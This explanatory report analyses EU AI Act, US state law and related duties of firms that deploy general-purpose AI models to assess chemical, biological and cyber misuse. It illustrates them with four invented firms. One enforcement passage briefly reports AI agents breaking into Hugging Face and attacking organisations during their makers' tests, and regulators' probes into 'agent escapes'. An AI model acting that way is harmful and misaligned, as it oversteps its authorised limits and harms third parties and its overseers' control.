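# What firms that deploy general-purpose AI must do about chemical, biological and cyber misuse

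## Who deploys general-purpose AI and how a deployer can change the risk of misuse

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract or explaining how an enzyme works. Well-known families include OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Few companies can train such a model, but many are deployers, meaning that they give one to their staff or sell a product built around it.

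The same breadth also helps people with bad intentions, because knowledge of chemistry, biology or software security that is useful to a student is also useful to an attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary federal guidance, mostly addresses companies that train models. It also has a part for firms that deploy them, because their choices of design, setting and use can raise or lower the risk of misuse.

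### The supply chain

The upstream developer is the company that trains the original model. Chip makers, cloud companies and sellers of training data supply the developer. The model then reaches everyone else in many different ways.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that users rarely run large language models themselves, because few organisations have the specialised chips, data and engineers. Most firms send text to a model and get text back through an API (an interface by which one program calls another). The model may run on machines belonging to the upstream developer, a cloud company that sells access to other makers' models, or a reseller. Zhou and colleagues note that a reseller's customer cannot verify which model produced a response without special checks. Such a firm does not know whether the maker's published safety tests apply to the model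 it is paying for. Firms can also download some models from sites such as Hugging Face. They can run these on rented machines or on equipment at their own premises, in which case *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) counts the firm as its own host.

Some deployers change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. This adjusts the model's parameters (or "weights"), the numbers that determine its output. A deployer that does this is called a downstream modifier, and it doesn't need to have the model in its possession. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data, with OpenAI supplying the computers and the firms supplying the data and expertise.

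An integrator builds a model into its own product, with or without changing the model first. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a software company that plugs a model into a tool for screening job applicants. The business user comes last, such as a hospital whose staff work with a finished tool. One large technology company may hold nearly all of these roles at once.

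Nobody seems to have a good count of deployers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) puts the number of people and organisations that modify other companies' models in the thousands. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models alone grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. These figures are old, and the paper's estimate leaves out firms that use a model without modifying it, which are probably the larger group.

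### Four example firms

Four invented firms will serve as examples from here on.

The first is a bank that buys an office assistant for its employees to draft letters and summarise documents. The bank does not change the model.

A start-up sells an AI laboratory assistant to research groups. Another company owns the model and runs it on its own computers. The start-up has added tools that search scientific papers and databases.

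A hosting company has downloaded a model, fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations and put it on its own servers as a chat service that anyone can sign up for.

The last is a security firm whose business is penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The firm has built an agent for this work, a program in which another company's model plans steps, runs tools, reads the results and continues with little human help.

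### Misuse risk, marginal risk and residual risk

Misuse risk combines the probability that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm with the size of that harm. Suppose one of the start-up's customers is not a researcher and wants help producing a toxin. This is very unlikely for any given customer, but the harm could be so large that the start-up can't ignore the risk. A bank employee asking the office assistant to write a fraudulent email is more likely, but would cause much less harm.

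The U.S. AI Safety Institute stresses that causing serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. The attacker may also need equipment, materials and a means of delivery, and existing controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything the model does.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model or product adds beyond what an attacker could do without it. An AI laboratory assistant that repeats a page from a textbook adds almost none, because the attacker could find the textbook in a library. It adds more if it works out why an experiment failed, because a lone attacker can't easily find an experienced colleague to do that.

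How much risk a deployer adds depends heavily on what counts as "without it". The bank's employees could subscribe to much the same model at home, and compared with that subscription, the bank's assistant adds hardly any risk. This argument is reasonable for the bank, but it would excuse nearly every deployer, since each could point to the others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that small increases in risk from one model release to the next can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable by itself, and the same is plausibly true of products.

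Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards (measures that prevent or detect misuse) are in place. Suppose the hosting company installs a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents, but one disguised request in fifty gets through. The risk from the requests that get through is residual. It is also marginal only if the answers give the attacker something they didn't already have.

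### What a deployer can change

A deployer can move these risks through what the system is able to do, which safeguards stay in force, and who gets access.

Capability is the least obvious of these, but a deployer can change it even after the model's maker has finished training. The deployer can connect the model to a web browser or other tools, prompt it to reason step by step, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or fine-tune it. It can also write scaffolding, which is software that organises the model's work over many steps, as in the security firm's agent. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Davidson and co-authors, who found that most such techniques improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have done. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The tests did not measure help with weapons, so the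 figures don't apply directly to that risk, but they suggest that even a small firm with a small budget can improve a model's abilities.

Search tools need particular care because adding one seems harmless. A model's maker can make it safer by removing hazardous material from its training data, so that it never learns, for example, the dangerous parts of virology. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences available, but add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it finds through a search tool. The laboratory start-up's literature search could therefore give the model some of the knowledge that its maker left out.

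Makers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and when they also run the model, they can add filters and monitoring. A deployer can add its own safeguards, such as a second model that screens each request and answer. A deployer can also unintentionally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, even on harmless data.

Access is the simplest of the three, and it may be the most useful for a firm that employs no chemists or biologists, because the firm can check that a customer is a real laboratory without knowing anything about toxins. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests asking whether each planned deployment changes how many people can reach the model and what level of access they have. Access matters most for the security firm, which can't make its agent safe by making it less capable, because an agent that can't find and exploit weaknesses is useless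 to it. The firm can instead decide who operates the agent and against which systems.

| Firm | What it adds to the model | Safeguards in its hands | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Nothing | Staff rules, usage logs, limits on topics | Its employees |
| Laboratory start-up | Search of papers and databases | Instructions to the model; its own filters on top of the maker's | Research groups that buy the product |
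| Hosting company | Fine-tuning | Everything outside the model, and whatever refusals survive inside it | Anyone who signs up |
| Security firm | Hacking tools and the scaffolding to use them over many steps | A fixed list of permitted targets, human approval of risky steps, logs | Its own testers |

It is unclear how much harm deployers' changes have caused so far. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases. They suggested this may be because it is hard to prove that a particular modification led to a particular harm, and because press reports on misuse tend not to look into whether anyone had altered the underlying model. The small number of cases is therefore weak evidence of whether such harm is rare or common.

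The same paper describes how knowledge about a model is split between its maker and its deployers. A deployer knows only part of how the model was developed and may break a safeguard without noticing. The maker is unlikely to foresee every tool and dataset that thousands of customers will connect to the model.

### Closed models and open-weight models

The laboratory start-up and the hosting company differ in one more respect, and it affects almost everything else they can do. The start-up uses a closed model: the maker keeps the parameters to itself and lets others use the model only as a service. The hosting company uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. ("Open-source" is a stronger term. As *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out, most makers of open models publish the weights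 but not the training code and data.)

With a closed model, two companies can block misuse. According to Zhou and colleagues, the maker or its cloud partner controls the model, the machines and the gateway, where it identifies callers, limits the rate of requests and enforces its content rules. The start-up controls the standing instructions, retrieved documents and tools that accompany each question. If someone misuses the laboratory assistant, the maker may notice even when the start-up doesn't, and it can cut off the account. When the maker repairs a fault in the model, every customer gets the repair. But the maker sees only that requests come from a start-up, and may know little about who typed them or why.

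A company that hosts an open-weight model can't rely on the model's maker to police its use. Once the weights are public, the maker can't see who uses the model, revoke anyone's access or recall it. The maker can publish a corrected version, but that helps only if the hosting company installs it. Whoever runs the model is therefore responsible for checking customers, filtering and monitoring, and Tse and colleagues describe download platforms and deployers as the main remaining points of control. Their framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in who bears responsibility after release. The technical point still holds, because a maker can't monitor a computer it has no connection to.

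Firms have good reasons to accept the added responsibility of open weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares them with a monitored API for enterprises. The API comes with updates and the maker's controls. Open weights let a firm keep data on its own premises, adapt the model and decide when to change versions, but the firm must run and maintain everything itself.

A company that hosts a small open-weight model has a strong argument against adding filters, since an attacker can download the same weights and run them on a laptop without any. The argument is weaker for the largest open-weight models. Running and fine-tuning these takes substantial computing power and skill, and Tse and colleagues think their misuse is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors. A public chat service lets people use such a model without that computing power or skill, so the marginal risk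 of hosting probably grows with the size of the model, at least until someone else offers the same model without filters.

Deployments often don't fit neatly into either category. Banks, hospitals and governments commonly have models run in environments they control or audit. Some makers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can also use to override safeguards. A model can also move from closed to open, but not back. For example, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through an API, and finally published the weights.

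### What "deployer" means

European Union law defines "deployer" narrowly. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which sets out the definitions of the EU's AI Act, defined a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", other than for private purposes. The Act calls a firm that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name a "provider", and one that builds a model into its system a "downstream provider". When the laboratory start-up sells its assistant, the deployers in this sense are therefore its customers, not the start-up itself.

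American guidance uses "deployer" and "deployment" more loosely. The U.S. AI Safety Institute groups deployers with companies that adapt models and build applications, separate from the "initial developers". Yet it also uses "deployment" for an initial developer's release of its own model, so a "pre-deployment" test in an American document is usually one the developer runs before any customer uses the model. In ordinary speech, a deployer is anyone who makes AI available to users. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer.

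Here, a deployer is any firm that puts another company's model into use, whether or not it changes the model. All four example firms are deployers in this sense, but OpenAI is not when it runs its own chatbot. The phrase "deployer under the AI Act" refers to the narrower legal sense. Under the Act, the bank is a deployer and the start-up is a provider. The security firm seems to be both, because it built its agent and also runs it. The hosting company is a provider of a system and may also have become the provider of a model, depending on how extensive its fine-tuning was.

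## When European Union law obliges a deployer to assess misuse

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable AI models to assess whether those models could help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A firm that deploys another company's model usually has no such duty. It takes on the duty if the law treats it as the provider of one of those models. This can happen when the firm changes the model very heavily, or when it sells a product in the EU that contains a model whose maker has ruled out the EU market. The firm may have a weaker duty if its product counts as "high-risk", a legal category with its own rules.

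### The firm's role

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. The model is the trained component, and the system is the finished product with its interface, instructions and tools. The provider of a model or system is the company that develops it and supplies it in the EU under its own name. A deployer only uses a system. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers established outside the EU.

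The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, applies these roles. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a lot of data takes roughly that much computation, so practically every well-known commercial language model qualifies.

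When a maker supplies its model to an integrator in the EU, the maker is normally the provider of the model, and the integrator is at most the provider of an AI system.

One exception concerns models whose makers rule out their use in the EU. If a firm obtains such a model elsewhere and then sells a product containing it in the EU, the European Commission treats the firm as the model's provider, even if the firm has not modified the model. This applies only if the maker excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". Any firm building on an open-weight model should therefore check the licence early for a territorial exclusion, because if the model is very capable, the firm would take on everything the Act requires of a leading AI company.

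### How much modification makes a firm a model provider

The European Commission considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models in particular could cause. Few firms could measure such a change, so the Commission offers an indicative test, under which the modifier becomes a provider if its modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

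Suppose the original training took 3×10^25 operations. The line is then at 10^25. Suppose also that the hosting company from the earlier examples fine-tunes this model on one billion tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. This is about as much text as several thousand novels. The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and only these "active" ones count.) A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. The company's fine-tuning therefore takes about

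6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^9 tokens = 6×10^20 operations.

This is about 1/17,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the company would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens, the sort of quantity used to train a large model from scratch. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in such estimates, and the gap here is so wide that even a much larger error wouldn't change the result.

Some computation outside the training run itself can also count. For models with systemic risk, a firm must include the computation it used to generate private training examples, even those it threw away. It can leave out testing, red-teaming and failed experiments.

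Firms that modify a model often don't know how much computation its original training took, because the maker hasn't published the figure. If a firm can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is one third of 10^25 floating-point operations (about 3.3×10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

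The lower fixed threshold is much easier to cross. A firm fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach it after about 56 billion tokens, which a well-funded company could do. If the original training had taken 6×10^24 operations, the firm's true threshold would have been 2×10^24, sixty times higher. A firm planning a large modification therefore has a good reason to ask the model's maker how much compute the original training used.

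It can also be unclear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the original provider's service, the provider keeps the weights. Under the guidelines, whether the customer or the provider modified the model depends on the individual case, and control of the weights is a factor that may decide it.

Once a modifier passes the threshold, its duties depend on the original model. If that model had no systemic risk, the modifier must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A firm based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties involves assessing misuse. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, as the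 original maker had to.

### Whether the high-risk rules reach weapons and hacking

The Act's high-risk rules cover AI in sensitive uses, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control, but has no entry for chemistry, biology or computer hacking. The infrastructure entry covers AI that helps keep an electricity supply safe, for example, but not AI that someone might use to attack one.

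Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. These duties are mostly about whether a system works properly for someone using it as intended. A firm that carries them out might discover an attacker, but they don't require it to look for one.

Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system it did not build if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The bank would become a provider if it turned its office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this article. The original provider must now give the new provider documentation, information about known failure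 modes and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

These rules could indirectly require some assessment of misuse. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the draft treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude them. A public chat service could then become high-risk because its instructions don't exclude such uses, and its provider would have to evaluate the risks from misuse.

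This seems unlikely to produce many assessments of biological or chemical misuse. The Act defines foreseeable misuse in terms of "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", which describes a recruiter's carelessness better than a terrorist's plans, although attempts at cybercrime on a public chat service are arguably foreseeable. A provider can also avoid having to assess misuse by stating that nobody may use its product for the listed purposes. Most will presumably do so, because a disclaimer costs much less than a risk-management system.

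The EU has, however, imposed a broader duty to prevent deliberate misuse for a different kind of harm. Its Omnibus regulation bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any system for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account, including foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards, and must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Suitable measures include refusal training, filters and abuse detection. An organisation that merely uses such a system breaks the rule only if it does so to make the prohibited material.

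This ban applies directly to integrators, because an integrator is the provider of its own system. It does not depend on a computing power threshold or a list of high-risk uses. The Act contains nothing similar for toxins, pathogens or malicious software. Such a duty would be harder to write for those subjects, because a filter can recognise a prohibited image more easily than it can tell a student's chemistry question from an attacker's. But the ban shows that EU law can require firms that never trained a model to have safeguards against misuse.

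### What the model's provider must assess and share

The Act's main duty to assess misuse is in Article 55, which applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add other models. A provider may argue that its model doesn't have systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made it safe. Safeguards count towards reducing the risk, but the provider must still assess it.

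Recital 110, an explanatory passage of the Act, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that deserve attention. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, turns the duty into ten commitments on safety and security in its *Code of Practice* (2025). A company that signs the code must identify the systemic risks of its model and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm. It must then gather evidence, test the model, estimate the risk and continue monitoring after release. It must also set criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to go ahead. It reports all this to the AI Office before release. An appendix requires every such assessment to cover chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

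Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way and can expect more questions. Small companies, including small modifiers that have crossed the one-third threshold, may write a less detailed report but must still do the assessment.

Firms that integrate a general-purpose model into their own systems see only part of the provider's safety work. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires the provider to give these firms information about the model. Providers that sign the AI Office's code agree to publish a contact address, hand over their documentation and answer further requests within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. They send the full safety report to the AI Office and publish summaries "as necessary".

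It is less clear whether an integrator can demand the results of misuse tests. Under the code, model makers promise further information where an integrator needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. The laboratory start-up could argue that a model's ability to help with dangerous biology is plainly a capability. The maker could reply that the results are confidential, and that the start-up doesn't need them to comply because the Act doesn't require it to assess misuse. The code protects trade secrets, and detailed results could also help an attacker. The start-up can probably expect a general description of the model's limits, but shouldn't count on getting the test results.

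Providers of some open-source models don't have to supply this documentation at all. To qualify, the model must have no systemic risk, its weights and basic information about its architecture and use must be public, and anyone must be free to use, change and redistribute it without paying. The European Commission says that a research-only licence fails this test, as does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A licence may still include proportionate safety restrictions. Models with systemic risk never qualify, however open they are. The exemption therefore tends to leave integrators of smaller open models with only what the maker has published. (How useful any of these documents are for planning an assessment is a separate question.)

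An integrator that thinks a model's provider has broken the Act can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, giving reasons. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for integrators by December 2026. This right belongs to firms that build systems on a model. The bank only uses a finished product, so it would have to take its concerns to the seller or a national authority.

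### The objection to counting computation

The obvious objection to the one-third test is that computation is a poor measure of danger. Fine-tuning that uses little computation barely counts towards the threshold, and search tools and scaffolding don't count at all. The counting rules add slightly to the problem. When a firm uses distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, the guidelines don't count the computation used to train the stronger model. A firm could therefore make a model considerably more useful to an attacker and stay far below the threshold.

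The European Commission defends the test mainly as proportionate. It does not think every modification should turn a firm into a model provider, and it wants conditions that are simple to check because so many firms have to check them. It says the threshold rises with the size of the original model because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more computation, so a single fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the test at present. It describes the test as "primarily forward-looking" and says it may change its approach.

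The defence also depends on who can foresee the danger. The Commission makes those who heavily modify a model responsible for systemic risk because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes and allow for them in its own assessment. That seems fair for a closed model, because the provider can try out harmful fine-tuning before it offers the service to customers, and can refuse or withdraw access later.

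For an open-weight model the reasoning is weaker. The maker can predict that someone will remove the safeguards, and can consider this when deciding whether to publish the model. After publication, only the firm that runs a modified copy can notice a problem, and the Act doesn't require it to look for one.

The one-third figure is only indicative, however. The guidelines say that each case needs its own assessment of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that deliberately trained a leading open-weight model to be better at finding software vulnerabilities would be unwise to rely on the figure alone. But the Commission would have to depart from its own figure to act against such a company, and the guidelines don't describe when it would do so. They are more explicit about the 10^23 test for general-purpose models, and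 allow exceptions to it in both directions.

Proportionality is a good reason not to give a ten-person company the duties of a leading AI developer, but a less convincing one for giving it no duty to consider misuse, since a much smaller duty could also be proportionate. Whether the law should add a smaller duty depends on what that duty would achieve.

### Dates, powers and enforcement

The European Union's Omnibus regulation postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the dates for model providers' duties.

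| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models new to the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties and impose fines |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
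| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it begin to apply generally does not have to meet them unless its provider significantly changes the design.

The AI Office can demand information from model providers, test their models, and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. A withdrawal would also hurt every firm whose product depends on the model. Fines for model providers go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For breaches of the new ban on intimate images, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives higher limits of 7% or €35 million.

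National authorities supervise most deployers. The AI Office supervises an AI system only if the same company or group made both the system and its model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. None of the four example firms meets either condition, so the AI Office, which has the most expertise in dangerous capabilities, would not normally supervise them.

Enforcement began within weeks of the August 2026 start date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

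The Commission soon turned to cyber incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations in similar circumstances. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, and warned that people might later use powerful models to develop biological weapons. In early November the Commission sent both companies more questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as they must, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press.

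In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

These cases involve model makers and agents that acted without permission in the makers' own tests, so they are little guide to how the AI Office would judge a poor assessment of deliberate misuse by a customer. There appears to be no public case under the Act against a deployer for failing to assess chemical, biological or cyber misuse, as expected, since so few deployers have a duty to assess it.

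### The four example firms

As a deployer under the AI Act, the bank must take measures to support its employees' understanding of AI, though the Omnibus softened this duty. It does not have to assess whether an employee could misuse the office assistant for an attack. If the bank used the assistant to rank job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027, but they would mainly require the bank to examine whether the ranking is fair and reliable.

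The laboratory start-up's search tools involve no training, so they can't take the start-up over the one-third threshold. As the provider of a system, it can ask the model's maker for documentation and complain if it gets none. But this applies only if the Act covers the start-up, and Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It isn't obvious whether a commercial product sold to research groups qualifies for the exemption. If it does, the start-up has no duties under the Act for that product, even though it has the clearest connection to biology of the example firms.

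The hosting company fine-tunes the model far too little to become a model provider, but it has more to check than the others. It must check whether the model's maker excluded the EU and whether its own terms of use rule out the high-risk purposes in Annex III. If its service can produce images, it has also needed safeguards against intimate imagery since December 2026. The AI Act does not require the company to assess the risk of letting anyone ask about nerve agents.

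The security firm's scaffolding adds no training computation, and penetration testing is not on the high-risk list, so the Act doesn't require the firm to assess whether someone could use the agent to attack targets that never agreed to a test. The maker of the underlying model must assess cyber misuse if the model has systemic risk, but the maker can't know which of the firm's employees have access to the agent or how closely anyone supervises them.

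## Laws and official guidance in the United States and other countries

No American statute seems to require a firm to assess chemical, biological or cyber misuse merely because it deploys another company's model. California, New York and Illinois have laws on catastrophic misuse, but these bind companies that train the largest models. The federal government has written voluntary advice for deployers, which is apparently still a draft. China and South Korea put more duties on firms that offer AI services, though few of those duties concern weapons.

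### Whom the state laws bind

The first of three state laws on advanced AI models, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the third, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The three laws share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because makers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

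All three laws use two definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained such a model or started to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers have to assess catastrophic risk.

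The Illinois details below come from the engrossed text of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Computation for a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
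| Revenue for a large developer | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Does later fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

### Whether fine-tuning can bring a deployer under these laws

Both the original training run and later fine-tuning count towards the 10^26 operations. If the hosting company from the earlier examples fine-tunes an open-weight model that its maker trained with 2×10^26 operations, the result is still a frontier model. But the hosting company doesn't become a frontier developer in California or New York, because both laws define one as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the maker used nearly all of it.

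A deployer could therefore come under these laws only by doing an enormous amount of training itself. The hosting company would need to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. It actually fine-tunes on one billion tokens, about 1/170,000 of that. A very rich software company might eventually reach the threshold through a huge amount of further training on an open-weight model. Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) also counts towards the total. As in the EU, search tools and scaffolding don't count.

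The Illinois definition is a little looser. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. The legislature probably meant that the developer must have used the computing power itself, which is the more natural reading and is consistent with the other two states' laws. But one could argue that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model is also a frontier developer, and that a bank that does so and has revenues above $500 million is a large one.

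Even on the looser reading, a small firm would have few duties. A frontier developer that isn't large must publish basic facts about its model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It doesn't have to assess anything, and the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers.

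An ordinary customer of OpenAI or Google should not have to file a disclosure statement under these two laws, because both require one only from large frontier developers. The penalty clause is worded more broadly. It covers "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without filing the statement, and neither law defines a large frontier model.

Lawmakers have considered separate thresholds for firms that alter models. A version of the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations. The New York State Senate's original RAISE text included models made by distillation if their computing cost more than $5 million. New York repealed that text and adopted the current one in March 2026. Neither threshold would have applied to the hosting company,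 but the distillation rule might have covered some well-funded start-ups.

California's legislature explained in SB 53's opening findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It accepted that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The findings don't cover firms that only deploy a model.

### What the makers must assess, and what falls outside

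A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Deployers can read these summaries for free, though the developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety.

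The assessments cover "catastrophic risk", which the state laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Chemical and biological weapons risks count only if the model provides "expert-level assistance", and cyberattack risks count only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. Much ordinary misuse therefore falls outside the definition. For example, if a criminal directs the security firm's agent step by step in an attack on a hospital, the attack is not a catastrophic risk under the state laws, however much the agent helps, because a human is supervising it.

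Two exclusions also matter to deployers. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Information in a textbook can therefore qualify, but information available only from other companies' chatbots can't.

The other exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If most of the danger of the security firm's agent came from its hacking tools, the model's maker could leave that danger out of its assessment. The firm chose the tools, but it has no duty to make an assessment. It is hard to predict how often this will happen, because "materially" is vague and no court seems to have interpreted it.

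From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor each year in which they have no financial interest, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of its report. The auditor decides whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosures. It does not have to repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities, so a deployer shouldn't read a clean audit as a finding that the model is safe.

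### California's voluntary audits

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

The final text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The agency must consider whether an auditor's staff have enough technical skill, and may suspend an auditor for misconduct or poor work.

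SB 813 expressly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to hire such an organisation. Its incentive is in a different clause. If someone sues over harm from the development, modification or use of AI, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A deployer could therefore want an audit for its own protection. (Liability belongs to a later section.)

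This could eventually help a firm like the laboratory start-up, which has no specialists in biological weapons and can't easily judge whether an assessor is competent. But it won't help much before 2028. It is also unclear whether any approved auditor will want to assess small products, or what that would cost.

### The federal guidance that addresses deployers

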